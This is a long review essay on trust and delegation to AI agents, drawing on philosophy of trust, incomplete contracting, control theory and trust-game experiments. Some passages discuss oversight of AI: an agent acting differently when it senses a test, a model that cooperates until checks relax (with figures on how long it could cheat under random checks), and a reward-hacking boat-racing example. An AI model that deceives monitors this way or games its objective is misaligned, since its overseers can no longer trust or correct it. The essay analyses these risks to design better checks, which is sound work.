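When someone bids on eBay, the site's software runs most of the auction. Ryan says that the bidder relies on the software but trusts the company, or the people in it, to keep the auction fair. The philosophers Jeff Buechner and Tavani extend trust to a whole network of people, organisations and artificial agents. They compare this to an airline passenger who gets poor service and resents the airline, with no particular employee in mind. Ryan replies that the passenger resents an organisation that has obligations, and that including machines in a network doesn't give the machines obligations.

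Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) avoid this dispute by treating trustworthiness as a property of a network of relations in which people still play a fundamental part, rather than of the technical object alone. *Trusting as a Moral Act* adds that an AI system's trustworthiness depends partly on how the people behind it represent its capacities. For example, an agent that handles routine accounts well is less trustworthy if its maker advertises it as a finance director than if its maker sells it for routine accounts.

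Carr gives what is probably the best argument for placing trust in the people behind a machine rather than in the machine itself. If someone else completely controls the trusted party, as an operator controls a remote-controlled crane, then one is really trusting the controller to make it act. This argument gets weaker as the agent gets more discretion, and discretion is the reason for delegating an open-ended task. The developer of a model decided how to train and test it, and may have done so carefully or carelessly, but did not decide that the agent should delete this company's logs on a Tuesday night.

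People can be responsible for a machine's actions even when they don't control them. Andreas Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a learning machine's actions, because nobody has enough control over them. Ryan answers that a carmaker is still responsible for a crash when its vehicle made the decision. He seems right about who should answer for the crash, but we can know that without knowing what the car will do, just as the Amsterdam bank learned nothing about the shipowner from Hambros's guarantee.

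The route back to a person also gets longer when agents work with one another. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes a developer's trust in an agent, one agent's trust in another, and an organisation's trust in the system as a whole. In two systems it describes, ChatDev and MetaGPT, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input with little checking of its meaning. A company that trusts its supplier may be depending on a handover between agents that nobody at the supplier has looked at.

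These views conflict less than they appear to. Ryan is mostly asking whom it makes sense to blame or resent, and that question does lead back to people. A principal deciding whether to hand the cloud bill to an agent needs a forecast, and the predictive view is the most useful of the three for that. Its usefulness is conditional, however, because theorists worked out their forecasts and remedies for people, and an agent has only some of the features they took for granted.

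### Which assumptions hold

**Several options.** Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree, made up of capacities such as representing the available behaviours, selecting among them, planning and learning. Even a sponge larva, which swims towards light and picks a place to settle, has some agency, and an AI agent has much more. Tavani's worry that Johnny Bot could not have done otherwise is about free will, but a principal's uncertainty about what an agent will do doesn't depend on whether the agent has free will.

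Almost every task leaves some options. A reader of Baier's article suggested that a child sent to post a letter at the corner has no discretion. Baier replied that the mailboxes in Washington were sealed on Inauguration Day. A child who found the box sealed would have to choose between waiting, looking for another box and bringing the letter home.

The principal also lacks information when delegating to an AI agent, but for different reasons than with an employee. An employer can't see most of what an employee does in a day. The software around an agent can record every command, but the principal then has 300 commands to review, and the record does not show why the model chose each one. The principal can also run the agent on a copy of the company's systems first and see what damage it does, which would be impossible with an employee.

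**Aims that may differ.** In the classical theory, the other party wants something for itself. Chai and Railton write that, for now, people set most of the end goals of AI agents, while the agents are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Those sub-goals and plans can still diverge widely from what people want. Baier's babysitter, who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better, means well but is untrustworthy as a babysitter because she has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to her. She needs to understand that the walls are outside her job, rather than to be paid extra for leaving them alone.

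Much of this could change if training gave a model lasting aims that nobody chose, so a lack of self-interest has to be checked because the definition of "agent" doesn't guarantee it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies methods for vetting staff to AI systems. It finds that the criteria of integrity, competence and consistency apply to AI systems reasonably well, while "benign intentions" is less clear-cut.

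A person who hopes for more work has a stake in the relationship, and so a reason to do the current job properly. An AI agent working on a company's cloud bill gains nothing if the company comes back next month. In *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, Buechner (2025) makes the much stronger claim that artificial agents cannot, even in principle, have a self of their own. The principal can leave that question open, because even an agent with a self would have to care about repeat business before the principal could count on that motive.

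A built-in restriction can sometimes replace the stake that an AI agent lacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a system credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives, whereas a human adviser can only promise to forget what a client said. But the paper also warns that firm commitments can prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and an agent that erases everything will also erase evidence of its mistakes.

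*Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (Pettit, 2004) bases its account of trust on how people respond to being watched. In this account, to trust people is to let them see that one is relying on them, expecting that this will give them a further motive to prove reliable. It works because people want others to think well of them. The act of trust shows them that the person relying on them already does, and that they could lose this good opinion, along with that of anyone looking on. Trusting people therefore makes them more likely to prove reliable. Pettit thinks this breaks down between strangers on the Internet, where nobody can see who the others are.

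Telling an agent "I'm counting on you" might well change what it does, because it gives the agent more text to work from. But so might "check each deletion twice", and there is no reason to think the first has any special power. The agent has no good opinion to lose, so the principal can't use that to motivate it. However, the principal can log everything the agent does without discouraging it, which is harder with people. Pettit quotes Thomas Hobbes to the effect that distrusting people dishonours them, and an employee who finds a camera over his desk may do less than he did before. Monitoring an agent can still mislead if it behaves differently when its surroundings look like a test, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

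**A response to reward and punishment.** Rewards during training shape what a model later does, but the principal usually starts using the agent after training has ended. A bad rating may improve a later version, but it can't make the current one more careful. The principal can't fine the agent either, because it has no money of its own. The same difficulty affects the trust game, an experiment in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. Everett and colleagues note that an AI system in the second role is unlikely to value the money as a person would.

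**A stable identity.** A customer who calls a builder's references knows that they are describing the person she would hire, even if he has changed since. A supplier can replace the model inside an AI agent without changing the agent's name, so earlier reports about the agent may describe a different model. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Ferrario argues that AI systems can persist through change. He counts two systems as the same if they perform the same technical function, are held to the same standards of trustworthiness and meet those standards at compatible levels. A retrained system can therefore still be the same system, and copies on different machines can count as one.

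This rule is sensible for a regulator deciding whether an updated medical system needs a new approval, but it helps a principal less. The customer first knows who the builder is, then infers from his past what he will do. Under Ferrario's criterion, somebody has to measure how the updated agent behaves before anyone can say whether it is the same agent, and the old record can't replace that measurement.

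Between updates, running many copies of an agent gives people more evidence about how it will do the next job. A builder may have finished 40 kitchens in his life, while copies of one version of an agent may do thousands of similar jobs in a week.

### What remains of the theory

Coleman's threshold applies to an AI agent just as it does to a person, a guide dog or a parachute, because it doesn't depend on motives. Suppose the agent would save the company $20,000 if it succeeded, and a serious mistake would cost $180,000 to repair. The company should go ahead if the chance of success exceeds 180,000 / (180,000 + 20,000), or 90%. If it first limits the agent's permissions so that no mistake can cost more than $30,000, the threshold falls to 60%.

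Reasoning from reputation does not work for AI agents. A human contractor might be able to save $3,000 by skipping the safety checks. If his customer found out, he would lose ten future jobs worth $1,000 each to him, and he puts the chance of discovery at one half. Skipping the checks would gain him $3,000 and cost him $5,000 on average, so the customer can expect him to do them, even if she thinks he is a scoundrel. An AI agent doesn't keep the $3,000 or suffer from losing the ten jobs, so the customer can't use this calculation to predict whether it will skip the checks and has to find out by testing.

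The supplier has a reputation to lose, so it has a reason to test the model before selling it, but much less reason to look into one customer's safety checks.

Other familiar precautions fall somewhere between these two cases:

| What a principal does | What it assumes about the other party | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asks previous customers | It is the same party, with lasting habits | Works for the same version on similar jobs |
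| Holds back part of the payment | It wants the money | May influence the supplier, not the agent |
| Says "I'm counting on you" | It wants to be well thought of | Works, if at all, as one more instruction |
| Spells out what is off limits | It can follow an instruction | Works if the agent understands and keeps to it |
| Finds a guarantor | Nothing, since someone else bears the loss | Works, but the guarantor must be a person or an organisation |
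| Has a second party check the work | The two make different mistakes | Weak if both are copies of one model |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If two engineers each miss one dangerous command in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of a model that each miss one in ten may miss the same ones, in which case the second check leaves the failure rate at 10%.

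## Models of when to trust, when to check and when to intervene

A principal who thinks an agent is too likely to fail can still delegate the job. She can write fuller instructions, check the work in progress, or limit the harm a mistake can do. Fuller instructions seem to take the least effort, since a sentence about the backups takes a few seconds to write. But economists and lawyers have known for decades that no set of instructions covers everything.

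### Why instructions run out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goal that people give an AI system to a contract. The ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that states what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. In practice, people can rarely write one. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

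Most of their reasons for such gaps apply to a company that asks an agent to cut its cloud bill by a fifth. The company may overlook something, such as an old database that feeds the year-end accounts. It may think of a case and decide that writing it down isn't worth the time. Some wishes are hard to verify, for example that the website should still feel fast. The company may also leave a question open on purpose because it will know more later. Whether to sign a three-year commitment depends on how much the agent can save by other means, so an instruction that settled this on the first day would be more complete but worse than one that left it open.

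In contract theory, an owner can fully align an agent's incentives with their own by selling the agent the project, provided the agent doesn't mind the risk and can afford the price. A consultant who paid a lump sum at the start, then kept every dollar saved and bore every dollar of damage, would make the same choices as the owner. This doesn't work for an AI agent, which can't afford the price.

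People can work with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that could fill in such implied terms itself. Language models have since learned many customs from text but, judging by Huang and colleagues' experiment, they still miss many of the terms a principal has in mind.

The gaps cause trouble even if the agent has no goals of its own, because it works towards the goal as written. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race, a problem that someone watching could have seen within a lap.

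### Feedback and intervention

Castelfranchi and Falcone, who broke trust down into beliefs about the other party, divide control into two activities. *Feedback* means finding out whether an action succeeded or whether some condition still holds. *Intervention* means changing the course of the task when something has gone wrong. Neither is much use alone. A company that gets a daily list of the backups an agent has deleted can't prevent more deletions unless it can also stop the agent, and without the list it won't know when to do so.

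They distinguish five ways to intervene:

| Intervention | What happens to the task | With the cloud bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The delegation ends | The company withdraws the agent's password |
| Substitute | Someone else takes over some or all of it | An engineer deals with the databases herself |
| Correct | The task itself changes | The company drops the target and asks only for savings on storage |
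| Specify | The task stays, with fewer choices left open | "Use smaller machines, but make no commitments" |
| Repair | The task stays, and someone adds what is needed to rescue it | An engineer restores a file so that the agent can carry on |

Stopping leaves the rest of the agent's work undone, and substitution takes the principal's time. Specifying takes only a sentence, but each new sentence reduces the agent's discretion, and a company that adds one after every report will end up with an agent that just follows a script.

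Feedback also has to arrive while a mistake can still be corrected. If the storage provider keeps deleted files for 30 days, a weekly check leaves plenty of time to restore any that were deleted by mistake. The check has to come before the deletion if deletion is permanent.

Control can work by changing what the other party does or by catching what it does wrong. For example, a visible security camera deters thieves, while a guard watching the feed from a hidden one can stop a thief at the door. AI agents lack much of what makes people behave when they are observed, such as fear of losing pay or reputation, so a company that monitors agents to deter misbehavior may not get that effect.

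Castelfranchi and Falcone say the controller can be the principal, a third party or even the agent itself. In each case, the principal must trust the controller to notice problems and act on them. A homeowner who doubts her builder and hires a surveyor still depends on the surveyor's competence and honesty, but she gains if the surveyor is easier to trust, perhaps because inspecting a wall is easier than building one. In the cloud bill example, the agent's own report that the backups are intact is the weakest evidence because it comes from the party being checked. A count from the storage provider is better, provided that the agent can't edit it.

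### Strict trust and broad trust

Control can seem both to undermine trust and to support it because trust has a strict and a broad sense. Strict trust is trust in the other party itself, while broad trust is trust in the outcome, taking any controls into account. Checking is at odds with strict trust, since a principal who is sure of the agent has little reason to check it. But checks increase broad trust, because they give a principal who doubts the agent grounds to expect a good outcome. For example, a company might have too little strict trust in an agent to let it manage cloud spending, but still do so after copying the company's backups to a place the agent can't reach.

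*How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) defines trust as "anti-monitoring", which means relying on someone, with a positive expectation, while doing little to supervise them. On this definition, trust comes in degrees. If two professors both think a doctoral student has a 90% chance of finishing a chapter on time, but one spends three hours a week supervising the student and the other spends none, the second professor trusts the student more.

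Loi and colleagues mean this definition to cover artificial agents as well as people. It can cover both because it doesn't depend on which qualities make the other party worthy of trust, but it does require both parties to pursue the same goal. Kant's neighbours weren't even relying on him in this sense, because he wasn't trying to help them tell the time. An agent working on the goal a company gave it fits the definition better.

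To keep their measure of trust simple, they count only supervision that costs the principal something. If a company replaced ten hours of reading logs with a program that costs almost nothing to run, the measure would show much more trust in the agent, even though the company was checking just as closely. The measure is therefore better at showing what supervision still costs than how much the company trusts the agent. That cost is often more useful to someone deciding whether to delegate.

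### What trusting has to beat

In Coleman's version of trust as a bet, a person who decides not to trust someone doesn't deal with them at all. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that people usually have other options, and builds a model in which the principal hires the agent either way and chooses between trusting and paying to check. Trusting must therefore bring the principal more than checking would, not just more than nothing.

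To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a worker promises to do work worth 100 to the principal for a fixed wage of 50. If he slacks, the work is worth only 40. The principal therefore gains 50 by trusting an honest worker and loses 10 by trusting a slacker. She can have the work inspected for 5. The inspection catches a slacker half the time, in which case she dismisses him without pay and gets no work.

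James assumes that workers differ in how much breaking a promise bothers them. The risk of losing the wage gives them another reason to keep their promise, so more of them work honestly when they know about the inspection. Suppose 70% are honest without an inspection and 90% with one. Trusting brings an average of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 10 = 32, while checking brings 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 39.5, so the principal should check. If the share who are honest with an inspection stays at 90%, she should trust only if at least 82.5% would be honest without one.

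If an AI agent replaces the worker and the threat of dismissal doesn't affect it, the share of good work is 70% with or without the inspection. Checking then brings 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 28.5, which is less than the 32 from trusting. Almost all of the inspection's value came from its effect on the worker's behaviour. To be worthwhile with an AI agent, a check has to prevent more of the damage by catching mistakes early enough for someone to correct them.

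Pay can still influence whoever runs the agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a supplier that carries out a task with language models and chooses which model and how much computation to use, without the principal seeing the choice. A supplier who keeps whatever money is left over has a reason to pick a cheaper model. The paper derives the best contract among those in which payment rises linearly with the result, and its predictions were close to the results of simulations calibrated on two tests with known answers. Open-ended tasks usually fall into a case the paper describes as much harder, where only the principal can judge what counts as correct.

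James adds a condition that separates what a principal knows about agents in general from what she knows about the one in front of her:

r / w > (L / G) × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of agents of this kind that would justify her trust, r is the chance that she trusts a good agent, and w is the chance that she trusts a bad one. G is the gain from trusting a good agent, and L is the loss from trusting a bad one, including the profit she would have made by checking. If she can't tell good agents from bad, r equals w, and the condition has the same form as Coleman's.

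Suppose 80% of agents are safe with a company's systems and L is six times G. The right-hand side is 6 × 0.25, or 1.5. The company tries each agent on a copy of its systems and would trust those that pass. If 90% of safe agents and 75% of unsafe ones pass, r / w is 1.2, and the company should keep checking even the agents that passed. If only 30% of unsafe agents pass, r / w is 3, and the company can stop checking those that passed. A high share of safe agents doesn't settle whether to check a particular one. Similarly, James's principal would rather check a known cheat from an honest pool of workers than a person of high principle from a dishonest one.

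For people, James bases the judgement on "relative temptation", the gap between the incentive to cheat and the strength of a person's character. Managers know that some employees will take pens, but they leave the office supplies unguarded because the temptation and the loss are small and a guard would cost more than the pens. A principal can't read an AI agent's character in this way, and so must rely more on the trial run.

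### How often to check

A principal also learns from a check what to expect from the next job. In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), Burnett, Norman and Sycara modelled the value of this information for software agents that delegate to one another. Before checking, the delegating agent works out how much one good or one bad observation would change what it can expect from its next delegation. If that difference is worth less than the resources the check would take, it doesn't check. Those resources include the time needed to use the information. The paper's example is security cameras, which may be cheap but need somebody to look at the footage.

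They simulated 40 agents with tasks to hand out and 500 that could do them, some reliable and some close to random. A success was worth 12, a failure cost 1 and a check cost 2. The delegating agents could ignore how much effort the other party made, pay according to results, pay for a check and reward the effort it revealed, count the other party's reputation as part of its reward, or keep the task. Four groups of simulations allowed more and more of these options:

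| What the delegating agents could use | Average gain per interaction |
|---|---|
| General trust only | 1.8 |
| Payment by results, without checks | About 0 |
| The same, with checks allowed | Rising to about 2.4 |
| The same, with reputation as well | About 3.6 |

Payment by results did worse than ignoring effort, because the delegating agents had no evidence of how much difference effort made. Suppose careful work costs a worker 2 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. A bonus for success has to be at least 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, to make careful work worthwhile. An employer who wrongly thinks careless work succeeds only 30% of the time will offer 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, and the worker will choose careless work.

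The best result, 3.6, depended on trustees with an incentive to protect their reputations, so a principal can't expect it from an AI agent. Even the rise from 1.8 to 2.4 came partly from paying for effort. The pattern of checking does carry over. Burnett and colleagues found that most delegating agents checked at the start and fewer did as they learned whom to trust. Checking never stopped entirely, because each agent had a 1% chance per round of being replaced by a new one. A supplier that swaps the model inside an AI agent creates the same situation, so a company that has relaxed its checks should go back to checking as it did at the start.

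People follow much the same pattern without using a formal model. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) had 152 people play twelve rounds of a game in which one player could trust another with money. When players had to choose to check what their partner had done, but checking was free, they checked every time. When a check cost a third of what they gained from a round of well-placed trust, they checked about half the time, mostly in the early rounds. They still trusted no less often than players who saw their partner's actions automatically. The pairs also earned as much in total, although more of the money went to the trusted partner.

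The weakness of checking early and relaxing later is that the other party may behave well only until the checks stop. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes such a party in a model of a population playing repeated games, where players tend to copy whoever is doing better. One strategy, called trust-based cooperation, checks every round until it has seen enough cooperation, then checks only at random. If it finds its partner cheating, it goes back to checking every round and answering each move in kind. The opposing strategy cooperates until the random checks begin, then cheats in every round.

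In most of Perret and colleagues' runs, trust took three good rounds to establish, and the chance of a check then fell to 25%. Their formula implies that the exploiter then cheats for about four rounds, on average, before a check catches it. If the chance of a check is 4% in a 50-round game, it cheats for about 21 rounds. A company that inspects one in 25 of its agent's jobs should therefore consider how much damage 21 bad jobs in a row would do. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals until they relax their oversight.

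In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, trust-based cooperation was still the most successful strategy at intermediate checking costs, and its presence raised cooperation. When checking costs were very high, always cheating was the most common strategy. In coordination games, where a player gains nothing by cheating a cooperative partner, adding trust made little difference unless players sometimes made mistakes.

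Part of its success doesn't transfer to delegation. A player who checks every round and responds in kind will retaliate after a partner's accidental slip, and the two may go on punishing each other for many rounds. A player who isn't checking misses the slip and keeps cooperating. This helps because most of the damage in such a game comes from the retaliation. When an agent accidentally deletes a backup, there is no retaliation to avoid, and the backup is lost whether or not anyone was checking.

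### The value of a check

A single formula can bring most of these considerations together. It extends Coleman's bet to include control, and the numbers below are only an illustration:

value = p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

The agent makes a good choice with probability p, which brings a gain of G, and otherwise makes a harmful one, which brings a loss of L. A control blocks a share d of the harmful choices and, by mistake, a share f of the good ones. A blocked choice brings neither gain nor loss, but running the control reduces the payoff by c.

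Take p = 0.75, G = 100 and L = 400. Without any control, the value is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25, and the company should keep the job. Other arrangements change the answer:

| Arrangement | d | f | c | L | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | −25 |
| A check that never blocks good work | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 400 | 45 |
| A check that blocks a tenth of good work | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 400 | 37.5 |
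| A way to undo most of the damage, but no check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Undo and the check that never blocks good work | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 60 |

The agent is equally good in every row. Strict trust stays at 75%, but the level the company needs before it can delegate falls from 80% without control to 50% with the check that never blocks good work.

In this example, being able to undo the damage does slightly better than catching four in five harmful choices, though the example treats undo as free. Undo also makes the check less valuable, since the check adds 70 to the value when a mistake costs 400 but only 10 when a mistake costs 100. In general, a check is worthwhile when (1 − p)dL is greater than pfG + c, meaning that the losses it prevents exceed the value of the good work it blocks plus its own cost. A company that has made its systems easy to restore may therefore be wasting money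 on a check it used to need.

The check lowers the chance of an expensive mistake from 25% to 5%, but the chance of cutting the cloud bill stays at 75%, because blocking a harmful choice doesn't complete the task. Raising that 75% requires one of the other interventions. If correction turned half of the caught choices into good results at no extra cost, it would add 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, for a total of 55.

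The share of harmful choices caught can also be misleading, because an average loss of 400 might combine many small mistakes with a few disasters. Suppose four harmful choices in five cost 100 each and the fifth costs 1,600. A check that catches all the small ones and misses every disaster still catches 80%, but the value is 75 − 0.05 × 1,600 − 10 = −15, which is hardly better than no check. Before relying on a catch rate, the company should find out which mistakes get through. It could hide a few disastrous commands in a test run and see whether the check stops them.

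### When control makes behaviour worse

The formula treats p as fixed, but people may behave worse because someone controls them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) tested this with a two-player game. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up. The other, the principal, receives two points for each point given up. Before the agent decides, the principal can leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. An entirely selfish agent would give as little as possible, so a principal who expects one should always impose the minimum.

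Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. The effect on principals' earnings did not steadily rise or fall as the minimum got stricter. As an invented example, suppose four agents give 0, 25, 30 and 35 points when left free, or 90 in all. With a minimum of 10 they give 10, 18, 20 and 22, or 70 in all. With a minimum of 20 they give 20, 22, 25 and 28, or 95 in all. Three of the four give less under either minimum, but the higher one secures enough from all four to offset what those three hold back out of resentment.

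Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 students. They too found that control had hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits. In a further experiment, 228 people made the same choices for a flat fee that didn't depend on their decisions, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People may therefore object to control more when a choice is hypothetical than when their own money is at stake. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

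In these experiments, the agent notices the restriction, takes it as an opinion about itself, minds being restricted, and does less. An AI agent may have no such feeling, but it could still reproduce the behaviour, because language models learn from text by people who do mind. On a related question, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) measures how agents respond to incentives without claiming that they feel loyalty or want to keep their position. Its evidence from real models covers only 60 tasks and two models, with no money involved.

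Models react to what they read about their situation. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which their behaviour changed with the contract, what others could observe and the social framing. In one of them, by Kirshner and colleagues, models playing the employer preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust. A model playing a worker in a written game may therefore respond to a bonus it will never receive. That leaves open whether it would do the same outside a game, when its work adds to a company's cloud bill.

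*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) comes closer to testing control. In 100 debates, language models used a more varied vocabulary when told that university researchers were watching than when told that nobody was. Vocabulary variety fell between the two when the supposed observer was an AI system. The experiment measured wording, which can change without affecting the quality of the work, so it doesn't show whether models work better or worse under control. A direct test would compare agents' mistakes on the same jobs with and without a sentence announcing a restriction.

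Until such results exist for its agent, a company can avoid some of the risk by building a limit into its systems without mentioning it in the instructions. The agent can't react to a restriction until it reads about it or runs into it. A stated minimum carries a different risk, which doesn't depend on resentment. An agent told to save "at least 5%" may treat 5% as the goal and stop there.

A reaction would matter more if the check were weak. With the check that catches 80% of harmful choices, the agent's chance of choosing well would have to fall from 75% to 36% before the company was worse off than with no check. If the check cost the same but caught only 20%, a fall to just under 73% would be enough.

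## Experiments comparing trust in people, machines and chance

Coleman's formula treats a stranger who may cheat like a coin that may land on the wrong side, if the odds and stakes are the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people also treat the two alike. They recruited 145 students in the Boston area and asked 85 of them to choose between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. The other 60 were their partners.

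Each student played one of three games. In the plain gamble, chance decided the outcome and nobody else was involved. In the shared gamble, chance also decided the outcome, but a partner received money too: $10 if the decision maker took the sure payment, $15 if the gamble went well for the decision maker, and $22 if it went badly. The trust game had the same payments as the shared gamble, but the partner chose the outcome and could gain $7 by choosing the one that was worse for the decision maker.

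Bohnet and Zeckhauser didn't simply ask people whether they would gamble. They asked for each person's *minimum acceptable probability*, the lowest chance of getting $15 at which the person would give up the sure $10. Someone who cares only about the average payment should answer (10 − 8) / (15 − 8), or 0.286. The actual answers were mostly higher:

| Game | What settles the outcome | Mean answer | Median answer |
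|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Chance | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Shared gamble | Chance, with money for a partner too | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | The partner's choice | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The rules gave people a reason to answer honestly. In the games of chance, the true probability was in a sealed envelope on the blackboard. In the trust game, it was the share of partners who had chosen to be fair. Anyone whose minimum acceptable probability was no higher than the true one got the gamble, and everyone else got $10. Naming a minimum above their real one couldn't improve people's odds, and it might lose them a gamble they wanted.

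In principle, this method also separates a dislike of being cheated from a low opinion of strangers, either of which could explain a plain refusal to trust. A student who thinks that most people cheat has no need to raise her minimum, because if she is right, the true share of fair partners will fall below it and she will get her $10 anyway. Of the 31 partners, 9 (29%) chose the fair split, which made trusting them almost exactly a break-even bet.

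The mean answers in the shared gamble and the trust game differ by 22 percentage points, although the money is identical. Bohnet and Zeckhauser put this down to a cost of betrayal on top of the lost dollars. In a later paper, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) expressed that cost in a formula:

minimum in the trust game = (s + b) / (1 + b)

Here s is the minimum in the shared gamble, and b is how much worse betrayal makes the bad outcome, as a fraction of the difference between the good and bad outcomes. With the averages of 0.32 and 0.54, b is about 0.48. The outcomes differed by $7, so if people value each dollar equally, being cheated felt like losing another $3.35.

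Other motives could produce the same gap. People may dislike handing control to someone else, find it tiresome to judge a stranger, or not want to depend on another person's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that their data can't rule these out. They prefer betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had shirked, which a dislike of losing control wouldn't explain. The motive affects what to expect with AI agents, since a principal gives up as much control to an agent as to an employee but may not feel betrayed by it.

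### Six countries and the problem of unknown odds

Bohnet and colleagues ran the three games with 688 more people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. They defined *social risk* as risk where other people's decisions are the main source of uncertainty, and *betrayal aversion* as the extra reluctance to take such a risk when it involves trusting someone. Including the earlier American results, people asked for a chance 15 points higher, on average, when a person decided. The gap ranged from 8 points in Brazil to 25 in Oman. It was statistically significant in four of the six countries, though in Switzerland only by a lenient standard.

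If betrayal harms people beyond the money they lose, compensation can't make up for all of the harm. Bohnet and colleagues point out that insurance and liability law reduce the money people lose when someone cheats them, but not the experience of having been cheated. A guarantor like Hambros might therefore protect people's money in a deal and still leave them reluctant to enter it.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, offer a different explanation, based on how people react to *ambiguity*, meaning unknown odds. Participants name their minimum before they learn the true figure. Li and colleagues argue that most of them see a single gamble with unknown odds, in which case their guesses about strangers and their unease about not knowing the odds can both affect the minimum they name. The argument that beliefs don't affect the answers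 assumes instead that people consider each possible true figure separately, for example refusing at 20% and accepting at 60%. Li and colleagues give numerical examples in which people who don't mind betrayal at all still produce the gap.

Li and colleagues then ran their own test with 248 students in Rotterdam, who bet on which of three things would happen. One group bet on the letter marked on a card from a deck whose make-up was unknown. Another bet on which of three snacks a partner would pick, and a third on which of three ways of dividing money a partner would pick in a trust game. A winning bet paid €15. For each bet, the researchers found what known chance of winning €15 the student considered equally good.

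The students mildly disliked unknown odds with the cards, but not with the snacks or in the trust game. Li and colleagues conclude there was no betrayal aversion, and cite two earlier experiments that also found none. However, students in the trust game responded less to differences in how likely an outcome was. People who react this way prefer to depend on chance when a good outcome is likely, and on a stranger when it is unlikely.

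Their test is less direct than the original in one respect, because the bets paid for any correct guess, including a guess that the partner would be selfish. Someone who wins €15 because her partner was selfish has hardly been betrayed. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to uncertainty about what a partner will do than of how they feel when they lose because of what the partner did.

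Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, measured participants' expectations and their attitudes to ambiguity, or unknown odds, in a trust game. Some participants faced a human partner and others a machine programmed to be fair with the same probability as a human. Neither expectations nor attitudes to ambiguity differed between the two groups. Attitudes to ambiguity did affect how much participants trusted, as Li and colleagues would predict. But even after allowing for these attitudes and expectations, participants trusted the humans less than the machine, and software that reads facial expressions detected more anger towards the humans. Ambiguity therefore seems to account for part of the reluctance to trust people, and something like betrayal aversion for the rest.

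### Advisers and delegates

An adviser that works towards a goal is more like an AI agent than a machine that copies the frequency of human choices, which is close to a loaded die. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) examined whether people fear betrayal by such an adviser, using an experiment that Kormylo's dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), describes in detail. In each of 40 rounds, 275 people recruited online could choose how much to invest in a risky asset or leave the decision to an adviser. Some had a business student they met on a video call as their adviser, and others had an algorithm. The same algorithm made the adviser's decisions in both cases, and it earned more than people did on their own.

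After ten rounds, some participants learned that the adviser might occasionally invest too much on purpose, in its own interest. Others learned that it might make an accidental error, and the rest received no warning. Over the next 30 rounds they used the adviser this often:

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Possible accidental error | 45.2% | 48.9% |
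| Possible self-interested decision | 29.1% | 46.2% |

Participants avoided the adviser only when it was human and they had been warned of a selfish motive. A warning about errors did not have this effect, so a general fear of bad advice is an unlikely explanation. Because the human adviser produced better returns, avoiding that adviser also reduced participants' earnings by $2.15 from an average of $10.29, or about a fifth, though the sample was too small for a precise estimate. When Kormylo repeated the experiment with 123 students and a different human adviser, the warning about a selfish motive reduced use of the adviser by 12 points and earnings by $2.13. It again made no significant difference to use of the algorithm.

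The comparison isn't perfectly even, because participants had seen the human adviser's face but no person represented the algorithm. Kormylo suggests that this social contact may have raised the fear of betrayal. It is also unclear how participants interpreted an algorithm that over-invests on purpose, and some may have thought it was an ordinary quirk of the software. There were signs that participants avoided the algorithm a little as well in the first ten rounds after the warning, but these soon faded.

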